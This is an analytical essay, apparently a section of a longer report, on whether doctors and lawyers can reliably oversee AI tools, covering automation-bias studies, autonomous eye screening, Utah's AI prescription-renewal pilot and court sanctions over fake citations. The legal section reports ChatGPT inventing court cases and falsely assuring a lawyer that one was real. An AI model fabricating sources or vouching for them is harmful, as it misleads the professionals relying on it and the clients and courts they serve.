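A more accurate machine is most useful in the cases the doctor would get wrong by herself, where she is also least able to judge its reasons. The rule works best for software that reminds her of things she already knows or could look up.

The conflict is only partial, because an answer can be easier to check than to find. A doctor who would never have thought of a rare disease may recognise it once the software names it, and can then order a test to confirm it. She has much less chance of checking a score that combines dozens of signals, each too weak to persuade anyone on its own.

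The FDA regulates software that fails the fourth condition rather than banning it, and can demand evidence about the software's record that no individual doctor could collect. In theory, doctors check what they can and the FDA checks the rest. But doctors usually sign off on the output of regulated devices too, except for a few that the FDA has authorised to work without review. Much therefore depends on whether doctors catch the software's mistakes, which researchers have tested directly.

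### Whether doctors notice wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when contrary evidence is available. The FDA says it can lead a doctor to follow wrong advice, or to do nothing because the software didn't prompt her. Cooley objects that the FDA's footnote supports this concern with only one article, published by an aerospace institute in 2004. The criticism is fair, but there is now better evidence from medicine.

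In an experiment that Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published in *Radiology* in 2023, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions presented as coming from AI. In the main set of 40 images, the researchers made 12 of the suggestions wrong on purpose. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82 and 46 per cent correctly, so even they misrated most of the images with wrong suggestions. Some of these mistakes might have happened without any suggestion, since the figures only compare right suggestions with wrong ones. Sánchez (2026) warns in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or weak designs and doesn't establish how large the effects are.

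The dermatologists who used CORA did better, keeping about two-thirds of their right answers when CORA was wrong. Chanda and colleagues argue that they were not deferring indiscriminately, since true automation bias would have brought that share close to zero. That seems right, but a reviewer who gives up a third of her correct answers when the machine is wrong is still an unreliable safeguard.

Pathologists had less trouble with a model's errors in a randomised trial run by the model's developers and reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and the researchers found only 12 in which a pathologist clearly made a mistake by adopting its error. Such mistakes were rare partly because the model was rarely wrong, but they occurred in a tenth of the observations where it was wrong.

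*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites evidence that people defer to software more as its output gets harder to check. This is the most awkward finding for the American rule because, if it holds, doctors' checks are weakest when they have the least other information to rely on. The paper also reports a simulated diagnostic study in which 223 health professionals were much less accurate with wrong AI advice than with none.

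### Whether explanations help her catch mistakes

The fourth condition assumes that doctors will judge a recommendation better if they can see its basis. In a study by Jabbour and co-authors, cited by Bokov and colleagues, 457 American clinicians diagnosed written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. On their own, they were correct about 73 per cent of the time. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered this to about 62 per cent. When the model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced it, their accuracy was about 64 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

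Explanations in words look more promising at first. For *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each from a medical journal's image quiz. One group worked without AI. The others got advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step argument were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors.

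Their figures give that conclusion little support. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw its step-by-step argument agreed with it 30 per cent of the time, compared with 25 to 31 per cent for those who saw only a diagnosis, so the argument didn't make them better at rejecting mistakes. It may have made them readier to accept right answers, but GPT-4 was also right more often when it wrote out its steps (80 per cent of cases, compared with 75 per cent when it did not). When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the argument had no significant advantage. GPT-4 alone also did better than any group of radiologists.

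Radiologists deferred most when shown the list of five diagnoses. When its first choice was wrong, they adopted that choice in 63 to 80 per cent of cases. This is only one experiment, but its result is awkward for the FDA's 2022 guidance, which favoured lists over single recommendations. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a long list seems complete, so doctors stop looking for a diagnosis that isn't on it.

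Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, would discourage people from asking models for reasons at all. They argue that the written steps, even if only rationalisations, look like human reasoning and so invite deference. They cite research in which giving an explanation raised people's trust even when its content was random, but they report no experiment of their own.

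Their advice seems too strict, because a doctor can check an argument without knowing whether the model really used it. If GPT-4 writes that a scan shows a cyst with a calcified wall, the radiologist can look for the calcium. But she can't tell from the argument whether the answer came from something else, such as the patient's age. In the Cures Act, "basis" could mean either the evidence for a recommendation or the process that produced it. A doctor can sometimes review the evidence, but she can hardly ever review a large model's process.

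### Whether she keeps the skill

A doctor also can't review software independently if she has lost the ability to do the task without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of unaided colonoscopies before the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and in 22.4 per cent of unaided colonoscopies afterwards, as Sánchez also reports. The study wasn't randomised, and the patients or the workload may also have changed between the two periods.

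A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, then without it again, and counted the examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
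|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software clearly helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before.

The Polish study measured doctors working without the software while they were still using it for other patients, whereas the Norwegian study measured doctors who had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using the software. The Polish study is more relevant to someone who has to sign off on the software's output, because she works with the software every day.

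The Norwegian result is also less reassuring than it sounds. For the experienced doctors, the data are compatible with a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one. These doctors had gained nothing measurable from the software, so perhaps they never came to depend on it. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and their improvement could have hidden a loss. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) even reports that training with such software improved trainees' later colonoscopies, but the study covered only six doctors and used existing records.

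### The clinician in the loop

Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue in *Clinician in the loop* (*The BMJ*, May 2026) that a reviewing doctor cannot serve as a failsafe. In their example, an endocrinologist examines a patient's thyroid with ultrasound and sees a harmless cyst, but the software flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the warning, the patient may receive unnecessary and possibly harmful care. If she overrules it, she has to document her decision, reassure the patient and justify not taking a biopsy. She may also be sued if the software was right, and the mock jurors' responses suggest that this worry is justified.

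Toro-Tobon and colleagues point out that the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend this kind of review. Doctors who are already short of time and attention must then catch the errors of systems they can't see into, which moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. In a *Lancet* viewpoint summarised by HIFA (2026), an online health forum, Rawan Abulibdeh and co-authors argue that such oversight often turns into cursory approval and offers more symbolic reassurance than protection.

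The experiments mostly support the claim that doctors are unreliable at catching errors, but that doesn't show that software would do better without them. The best evidence for keeping doctors involved comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. The software sorted the mammograms by risk, and most then went to one radiologist instead of two. Radiologists still decided whom to recall. According to Sánchez, they found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, with 44 per cent less reading work. Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5 per cent in both groups.

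This trial is a much larger and more realistic test than any set of written cases. It shows that radiologists can do better with software than without it. But no group of women had their mammograms read by the software alone, so the trial can't show how much the radiologists added.

A doctor can also check things other than the software's reasoning. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment by Edström and co-authors in which 20 people scanned the same five patients with ultrasound. The software's accuracy ranged from 40 to 100 per cent depending on who held the probe, because the probe's angle and pressure change the image the software receives. Somebody in the room doesn't need to understand the model to notice a bad image, a mixed-up record or a patient the software wasn't built for. The FDA's disclosures about inputs and intended patients are well suited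 to this narrower job. These checks are a good reason to keep a person involved even when she can't judge the diagnosis.

Doctors who do more than this need to overrule the software sparingly. The lung model was wrong 120 times and right 5,144 times. If pathologists corrected half of its errors, they would gain 60 right answers, but they would lose that gain if they also overruled it in just over 1 per cent of the cases where it was right. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the software's result and the final decision, which would give a hospital the log of disagreements it needs to judge its reviewers.

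Duke Health's *Comment* summarises an article by van de Sande and two co-authors, who want to keep review but accept that a doctor's presence is not enough. They think her judgment protects patients only if she knows the system, has time to assess its outputs, has the authority to challenge them, and can intervene in practice. Hospitals could provide all of this, and many of the BMJ authors' complaints are about hospitals that don't. These conditions would help the endocrinologist, who can take another look at the nodule, more than the screening radiologist, who might still see ordinary tissue however long she studied the shaded patch.

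### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Under the Cures Act, a doctor's ability to check software is a reason to regulate it less. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act instead requires human oversight for systems that the law already treats as high-risk. As *Beyond Automation* summarises it, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer should be able to understand what the system can and can't do, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output and, where appropriate, disregard or reverse it or interrupt the system. Article 26 requires whoever uses the system, such as a hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Separate data-protection rules cover decisions that software makes alone.

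These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postpones the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The later date should therefore apply to most medical devices.

The European approach has the advantage of giving hospitals their own duty. The Cures Act's fourth condition is about what the maker intends, so it doesn't oblige a hospital to give doctors time to read the disclosures. Article 14 doesn't require doctors to understand the model's reasoning, so an opaque screening system could probably comply if radiologists understood its limits, could interpret its score and were free to reject it.

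Staying alert to automation bias is the weakest part of the requirement. Sánchez cites a trial in which wrong advice still misled doctors trained in AI literacy. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, recommends "explainability dashboards" and set procedures for overruling the software. The dashboards may achieve less than the procedures, because explanations did little to help doctors reject wrong advice in the experiments. The duty to support overseers could do more if courts and regulators take it to include giving them enough time, which *Beyond Automation* argues is necessary for meaningful supervision. Under that reading, a hospital that allowed its radiologists a few seconds per scan would find it hard to show that it had complied.

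## Medical systems that act without a doctor's approval

If doctors can't reliably catch a system's mistakes, a regulator could test the system thoroughly and let it work without their approval. The FDA did this in 2018 with a system that detects diabetic eye disease, and in 2026 Utah began trying something similar with repeat prescriptions. The systems still make errors, so both arrangements need another way to find them and somebody other than the doctor to pay for the harm.

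### An eye test without an eye specialist

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensing layer at the back of the eye. Systematic screening prevents most of the resulting vision loss, but *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* points out that ophthalmologists are scarce, patients don't always turn up and doctors don't always refer them. IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, is software that screens patients at the family doctor's office, where a trained staff member photographs their retinas. According to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*, the software gives a result immediately, without a specialist reading the images, and sends it to the patient's record.

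The software may report only whether the patient has more than mild diabetic retinopathy, including swelling at the centre of the retina. If the result is positive, the clinic should refer her to an eye specialist, who examines the eye and decides on treatment. If it is negative, she should return for screening in 12 months. In its 2018 announcement, the FDA warned against using the software to look for any other disease, or on patients who already had symptoms such as persistent loss of vision.

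The evidence came from a trial of 900 people with diabetes and no history of the eye disease, reported in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. Certified photographers also took wider and more detailed images of each participant's eyes, and a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin graded them. Measured against those grades, the software detected 87.2 per cent of the people with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7 per cent of the others. It could give a result for 96.1 per cent of participants. The researchers had set thresholds in advance of 85 per cent for detecting disease and 82.5 per cent for correctly clearing people without it. Detection passed only narrowly, and the data are compatible with a true rate from 81.8 to 91.2 per cent.

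About 24 per cent of the participants had the disease. Among 1,000 similar people with usable photographs, the software would flag about 279, of whom 208 would have the disease. It would clear the other 721, including about 30 who have it. The specialist will soon discover the 71 false alarms, but the 30 missed patients aren't due for another check for a year. If the software's errors were independent from one year to the next, it would miss less than 2 per cent of people with the disease twice in a row. The errors probably aren't independent, since whatever made the damage hard to detect the first time may still be there.

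The trial compared the software with a reading centre, not with doctors, so it doesn't show that the software is better than an ophthalmologist. It didn't need to show this, because many of these patients would realistically get no examination otherwise. But an ophthalmologist would notice things the software ignores, such as signs of glaucoma. In the English case about the child's X-ray, the court held the radiologist responsible for everything visible in the image. When the software reads the photograph, nobody takes on that wider responsibility. This makes the maker's task easier to test, but the patient gets less than a full eye examination.

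### A maker that accepts liability

A family doctor usually can't read these photographs well enough to check the result, so it would be hard to justify holding her liable for the system's errors. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the manufacturer assumes liability by contract in place of the clinicians, an arrangement the paper calls "innovative but exceptional". Michael Abràmoff, the ophthalmologist who founded the company, has argued that makers of autonomous systems should accept liability for how those systems perform.

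The promise also makes commercial sense, since few clinics would buy a test that exposed them to claims over a diagnosis they couldn't make themselves. The company also knows how often the software misses the disease, so an insurer can estimate how many claims to expect.

But the contract works like an indemnity clause in reverse, so the patient still needs a valid claim, and she may not have one if the software missed her condition but misses no more often than disclosed. "Accepting liability" could mean paying for every such miss, or only paying in the doctor's place when a patient proves that somebody was at fault.

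### Repeat prescriptions in Utah

Utah can agree not to enforce some of its rules against a company that wants to test an AI service. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025, lets the start-up Doctronic use its AI to authorise prescription renewals for twelve months, with one possible extension of up to a year. The state announced the pilot on 6 January 2026.

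A patient first proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old prescription label. The system compares the photo with records from Surescripts, a network that records which medicines pharmacies have dispensed. It then asks her what the drug is for, whether it works, what side effects she has noticed, what else she takes and whether her health has changed. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug or change a dose. The case goes to a doctor if Surescripts shows a different dose, if the patient's answers conflict or suggest a complication, or if she or her pharmacist asks for one.

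The list has about 190 drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression, as well as contraceptives and blood thinners. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) says the list excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. Despite the last exclusion, the list includes metformin, a diabetes drug that the memorandum gives as an example of one for which a doctor would want to see recent kidney tests.

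The contract reduces the doctors' role in three phases. Doctors review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy, and every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it has gone. From then on, they review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported that doctors would check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, which would be a much stricter test. The contract counts 250 patients across about 190 drugs, so the first phase could end before doctors have reviewed any renewals of some of the riskier ones.

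The small number of patients is a problem even without that. If the true rate of dangerous mistakes is *p*, the chance of seeing none in 250 independent cases is (1 − *p*)^250, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 1.2 per cent. So a first phase with no dangerous mistakes would be compatible with a true rate of roughly one patient in 80. After 1,250 patients without one, the same calculation gives about one in 400.

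Under the contract, a clinician working for Doctronic may still appear as the "named prescriber". The state promises not to discipline her for relying on the AI as long as she only lends her name and has no direct contact with the patient or another health-care provider. Her name satisfies the paperwork but no longer shows that she has judged the case. The promise covers only discipline by the state, and the contract leaves patients' legal remedies unchanged, so a patient could presumably still try to sue her.

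### What the first results measured

Doctors kept approving every renewal in the pilot long after early reports had described AI as renewing prescriptions without a doctor. In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) wrote that the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. In October, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report, still described a doctor's approval as required.

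TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the results of the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. It referred the other 28 per cent to a doctor, who considered the referral appropriate in 69 per cent of them and overcautious in the rest. At these rates, the AI would recommend 720 renewals out of 1,000 requests, and the doctor would want more information, such as a laboratory result, before approving about 65 of them. In the second phase, the doctor would discover that this information was needed only after the renewal had gone to the pharmacy.

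Agreement is also a weak substitute for a measured error rate. The doctors judged whether renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered, so they could miss a symptom it had failed to ask about. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has started an independent review. Nobody compared the patients with similar patients who renewed through a doctor. The pilot therefore can't show that the AI is any safer than a doctor, although Adam Oskowitz, a surgeon who co-founded Doctronic, called it "infinitely safer than a human doctor", according to Becker's.

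In a status report about three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* said that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious incident. Doctronic had rated the risk from disagreements between its AI and its doctors as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers found weaknesses that someone could exploit by deliberately misusing the system, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. It said it had no robust evidence of benefits yet.

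### Insurance and small print

Doctronic has bought malpractice insurance that, according to Becker's, holds the AI to the same standard as a physician. Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* reports that the company calls the policy the first of its kind. The contract requires Doctronic to have sufficient financial resources but sets no minimum coverage.

The company's terms of service undermined the insurance. According to the state's memorandum of May 2026, the terms denied any liability for medical malpractice and limited damages to the greater of $200 or six months of fees. Renewals cost $4, so the limit for most patients would be $200. An insurer pays only what its customer owes, so if a court had enforced these terms, an injured patient could have received almost nothing, however generous the policy. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause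 and lifting the limit for prescription renewals, because Doctronic was in effect exercising the clinical judgment for which doctors face malpractice claims.

Michelle Mello, a health-law scholar at Stanford, also found the contract unclear about what Doctronic owes patients whom its AI injures, according to TechTarget. She says courts have not settled the question, mostly because no one has brought it to them. Utah could have removed some of the doubt by requiring Doctronic, in the original agreement, to remove the disclaimers and carry a minimum level of insurance.

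### Complaints and changes

Utah's medical licensing board learned about the pilot from the news. In the spring of 2026, 11 of its members asked the state to halt it. They argued that a renewal is a chance to reassess the patient, adjust doses and look for side effects and interactions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) answered that a licensed physician was still reviewing every renewal. That was a fair reply to the demand for an immediate halt, but it did not address the later phases, in which most renewals would reach the pharmacy without a doctor's review.

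In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, described a patient who mentions a headache or a rash when she comes for a renewal. A clinician then has to work out whether the drug caused it. Doctronic also asks about new symptoms, but it relies on the patient's answers and can't examine her. Its chief executive told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that it leaves patients to tell their doctors, so her usual doctor may not hear about the renewal. Doctronic does update the dispensing record, which the doctor can look up.

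The state's best defence is that the old system is less careful than the board's description suggests. According to the memorandum, doctors often approve renewals from a queue, with little review of recent tests. Utah also lets pharmacists supply a limited emergency refill of many drugs without asking the prescriber. Requiring full medical records from Doctronic would therefore hold it to a higher standard than some human prescribers meet. But the memorandum concedes that a patient's history matters most in long-term illness, and that a pharmacist at least sees the patient in person.

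The office recommended a compromise under which Doctronic would have to encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and note why any patients refused both. The office also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and screening patients on three blood-thinning drugs for signs of bleeding before each renewal. By November the state had dropped two drugs and kept the programme, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

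*Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) describes three more pilots that the state announced on 5 October 2026. One of the companies, Nolla Health, uses AI to analyse photographs of the patient's face and write *first* prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels, though each prescription still carries a clinician's name.

The state seems to have learned from the complaints when it made its agreement with Nolla. Nolla met the licensing board in advance, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that Nolla can move to the next phase only if its AI and the reviewing doctors agree in at least 95 per cent of cases and the AI misses no patient whom the drug's safety rules exclude. Doctronic's contract lists similar measures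 but sets no pass mark. Doctronic's 91 per cent would fall short of Nolla's threshold, although the two systems handle different drugs and decisions.

### Federal and state law

Doctronic has Utah's permission but no federal authorisation. According to KUER's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its own requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene. Utah can't waive federal law, and the FDA could still decide to intervene.

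The Healthy Technology Act, which Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025, would resolve this by letting an AI system count as a practitioner who may prescribe drugs. The state would have to authorise the system, and the FDA would have to approve, clear or authorise it. KUER's account of federal law suggests that the bill had not passed by July 2026, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027. The bill is stricter than Utah's pilot in one respect, because Doctronic would need the kind of FDA review that IDx-DR went through.

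Some states have moved in the opposite direction. In August 2025, Illinois passed a law that forbids AI from making therapeutic decisions or conducting therapy, and requires a licensed professional to review and approve any treatment plan AI drafts. The law covers psychotherapy, not prescriptions, but it is still much stricter than Utah's approach. Utah has let another company, Legion Health, use AI to renew prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs, with immediate referral to a clinician if the patient shows signs of suicidality or mania.

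### What takes the place of the signature

| | IDx-DR | Doctronic |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Detect one eye disease | Decide whether to renew any of about 190 drugs |
| Main evidence before use | Trial with 900 people, against a specialist reading centre | Company study of 500 urgent-care cases |
| Measured errors | Misses about 13% of cases and falsely flags about 9% of people without the disease | No error rate, only agreement with its own doctors |
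| Next check by a person | Specialist after a positive result, usually none after a negative one | Doctor before each renewal at first, later a monthly sample |
| Who pays | Maker accepts liability by contract | Company has insurance, but its terms denied malpractice liability |

The case for letting IDx-DR work without a doctor's approval is stronger than the case for Doctronic, mainly because IDx-DR's maker measured its errors before selling it. In Doctronic's 500 cases, which concerned a different task, the AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's 81 per cent of the time and its treatment plan matched 99.2 per cent of the time. Treatment plans can evidently match when diagnoses don't, so the higher figure is weak evidence that the AI would notice that a drug had become dangerous.

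Many doctors object that a company has no medical licence to lose. Utah can end Doctronic's agreement at any time and for any reason, which would stop all its renewals at once, whereas suspending a doctor affects only her patients. But the state has few milder sanctions. It can demand reports and a plan for correcting a problem, but its only other option is to cancel the agreement, which officials may hesitate to do once thousands of patients depend on the service. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, has called for a licensing system for AI, TechTarget reports. Licences with conditions, fines and suspensions could provide many of the milder sanctions the state lacks.

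Patients also lose a person who can explain the decision. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that medicine is about "judgment, context, and accountability" as well as answers. The loss is modest with IDx-DR, because a family doctor can explain what a positive result means and how often it is wrong, as with a blood test, and the specialist can later show the patient what is wrong with her eye. Doctronic's patients can ask for a doctor at any stage, and the company promises to log every decision. But a patient who doesn't know that a renewal was risky has no reason to ask, and a log of what a language model wrote may not show why it reached its answer.

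The strongest objection is that success at a narrow task doesn't carry over to a broader one. Digital Diagnostics, which makes the eye test, accepted that even a change of camera called for new evidence. It funded a study at eight clinics, described in *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, to test a version for a cheaper handheld camera that takes one picture of each eye instead of two. Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes or extends an accepted system without the scrutiny it first received. Utah expanded from renewals to new prescriptions within a year, though the expansion was mild because Nolla needed its own agreement and may prescribe only creams and gels.

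A company could test each new task separately. That works for acne or a second eye disease, but it soon becomes expensive. Reviewing 250 patients for each of Doctronic's 190 drugs would take 47,500 reviews. Open-ended diagnosis covers thousands of diseases, many so rare that a company would struggle to find 250 patients with any one of them.

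## Lawyers who certify work done by software

American and English courts have not followed Utah's example and still require a lawyer to sign for whatever software contributes to a lawsuit. What she can honestly certify depends on the task. She can look up a citation in a minute or two, but if software has sorted three million emails, too many for her to read, she can certify only how she ran the search and how well it worked.

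### Invented cases in New York and London

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca replied that he had sued too late. Mata's lawyer Steven Schwartz, who normally worked in the state courts, asked ChatGPT for cases that would extend the deadline, and it made them up. Judge Castel of the US District Court for the Southern District of New York describes what followed in *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in June 2023.

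Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the document. LoDuca read it for flow and grammar. He didn't open any of the cases it cited or ask Schwartz about his research, because he had worked with Schwartz for more than 25 years and trusted him. Schwartz tried to look up one of the cases, *Varghese*, and couldn't find it, but he assumed it was unpublished or hard to get.

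Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find most of the cases. When Judge Castel ordered LoDuca to produce them, he swore an affidavit that Schwartz had prepared and attached excerpts that ChatGPT had generated. One of these, *Varghese*, begins as a claim over one man's death and turns into another man's complaint about an overbooked flight. Anyone who read the first few paragraphs would have noticed. Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm jointly, and made them write to their client and to every judge whom ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion. He wrote that things would have looked quite different if they had admitted the truth early.

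The High Court case *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025) concerned a homeless man who wanted the council to house him while it reviewed his case. Sarah Forey, a trainee barrister, signed a document that cited five cases that don't exist. One of the citation numbers belonged to a dispute about a charity's business rates. She also wrote that the law *requires* a council to provide housing during a review, but the statute says only that it *may*. After the council's solicitor pointed out the problem, the law centre that had instructed her sent a reply she had drafted, which treated the citations as "cosmetic errors". A judge ordered Forey and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each.

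He couldn't determine whether she had used AI. She denied it, and later said she might have relied on AI-generated summaries in search results without realising what they were. The senior judges who took up the case held that a lawyer must check any research, whether from a chatbot, a trainee or an internet search, against an authoritative source such as the official law reports. They found that her conduct met the threshold for contempt proceedings but left the matter to the barristers' regulator. In a second case heard with hers, a solicitor had relied on research that his client had done using AI tools. Of the 45 cases cited, 18 did not exist.

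The judges cleared the law centre's paralegal completely, although she had sent the reply. She had passed every query to the barrister and to her supervising solicitor, and had done what the solicitor told her. The judges expected more from the people with the authority and training to check.

### What the signature promises

In American federal courts, the duty comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A lawyer who signs a filing certifies that, to the best of her knowledge after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a reasonable argument for changing it. She doesn't promise that the court will agree with her. She can also break the duty after filing, by defending an argument that she has since learned has no basis.

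A lawyer whose opponent asks for sanctions has 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing. After that, the judge can sanction her for an unreasonable mistake, even an honest one. A judge in New York who acts without such a request, as Castel did, must find bad faith before imposing sanctions. Castel thought that signing after no inquiry at all showed bad faith, while a poor inquiry might be only unreasonable.

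The National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You're Out* describes another New York case, in which the lawyer had even less to do with what was filed under his name. He let other people use his electronic filing account to submit papers that he had not written, reviewed or authorised. One of the papers still contained the words "Here's a revised and more coherent version of the text". The magistrate judge treated this leftover text as evidence that the lawyer had abandoned a duty he could not delegate.

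The American Bar Association's ethics committee gave more general advice on generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024. The opinion isn't binding, because each state sets its own rules for lawyers. The committee advises lawyers to check citations before filing them, but says the amount of other checking should depend on the tool and the task. For instance, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts need not read them all if she has already tested the tool on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate.

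One reason not to treat citations the same way is that they are quick to check. At two minutes each, 60 citations take two hours, and in Learned Hand's terms that burden is tiny compared with the possible loss. Better software hardly weakens the case for checking. If a program invents one citation in 100, and its errors are independent, a brief with 60 citations has a 45 per cent chance of containing at least one fake. If it invents one in 1,000, the chance is still about 6 per cent.

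A lawyer must check that a cited case supports the argument as well as that it exists. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and co-authors, in which specialist legal research tools hallucinated 17 to 33 per cent of the time, even though they look up real documents before answering. A genuine case may not support the argument, as Castel found with most of the genuine cases cited in *Mata*. The lawyer has to read the case to find out, which takes longer than looking it up. But a lawyer who reads it can usually tell whether the software was right, unlike the screening radiologist with her shaded patch.

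### A check that relied on more AI

The National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a 2026 decision in the trademark case *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*. The defendant's lawyer put a brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. Fourteen of the 60 cases it cited did not exist. When Judge Failla asked him to explain, his written answer contained another false citation, and so did the next brief he tried to file.

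Three rounds of review are no better than one if none of them includes checking a reliable source. Schwartz had made the same mistake on a smaller scale when he asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case and got the answer that it was. A program that looked up each citation in a database of judgments would be an independent check on whether the cases exist. But it wouldn't satisfy the rule Failla applied, which requires lawyers to read the cases they rely on.

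In February 2026 the judge entered judgment against the lawyer's client without a trial. In October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 to the lawyers who had uncovered his use of AI, after he had given them the "runaround" about paying (Eslinger, 2026, *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*). The second order seems better aimed, because the first put much of the loss on the client, the party least able to check a citation. Clients are normally bound by what their lawyers do in court. A client can sue a careless lawyer afterwards, but it usually has to prove that it would have done better with a competent one.

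Judges can also find a breach without punishing everyone who signed. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had breached the professional rules but sanctioned only two of them. The third had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors. By contrast, *Atty Can't Duck Sanctions Over Alleged AI Fake Citations* (Muyskens, 2026) reports that a federal judge in Massachusetts refused in November to reconsider sanctions that included removing a lawyer from the case.

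Fines and publicity have not stopped material invented by AI from reaching courts. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material, along with a few in which AI use was only alleged. The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* reported 129 cases on the list around May 2025, when it was growing by just over 30 a month. By April 2026 Charlotin had identified 1,352. Vaquill AI, a legal-software company, found 2,184 on his page in October, 1,492 of them American, so the list had been growing by about 150 cases a month.

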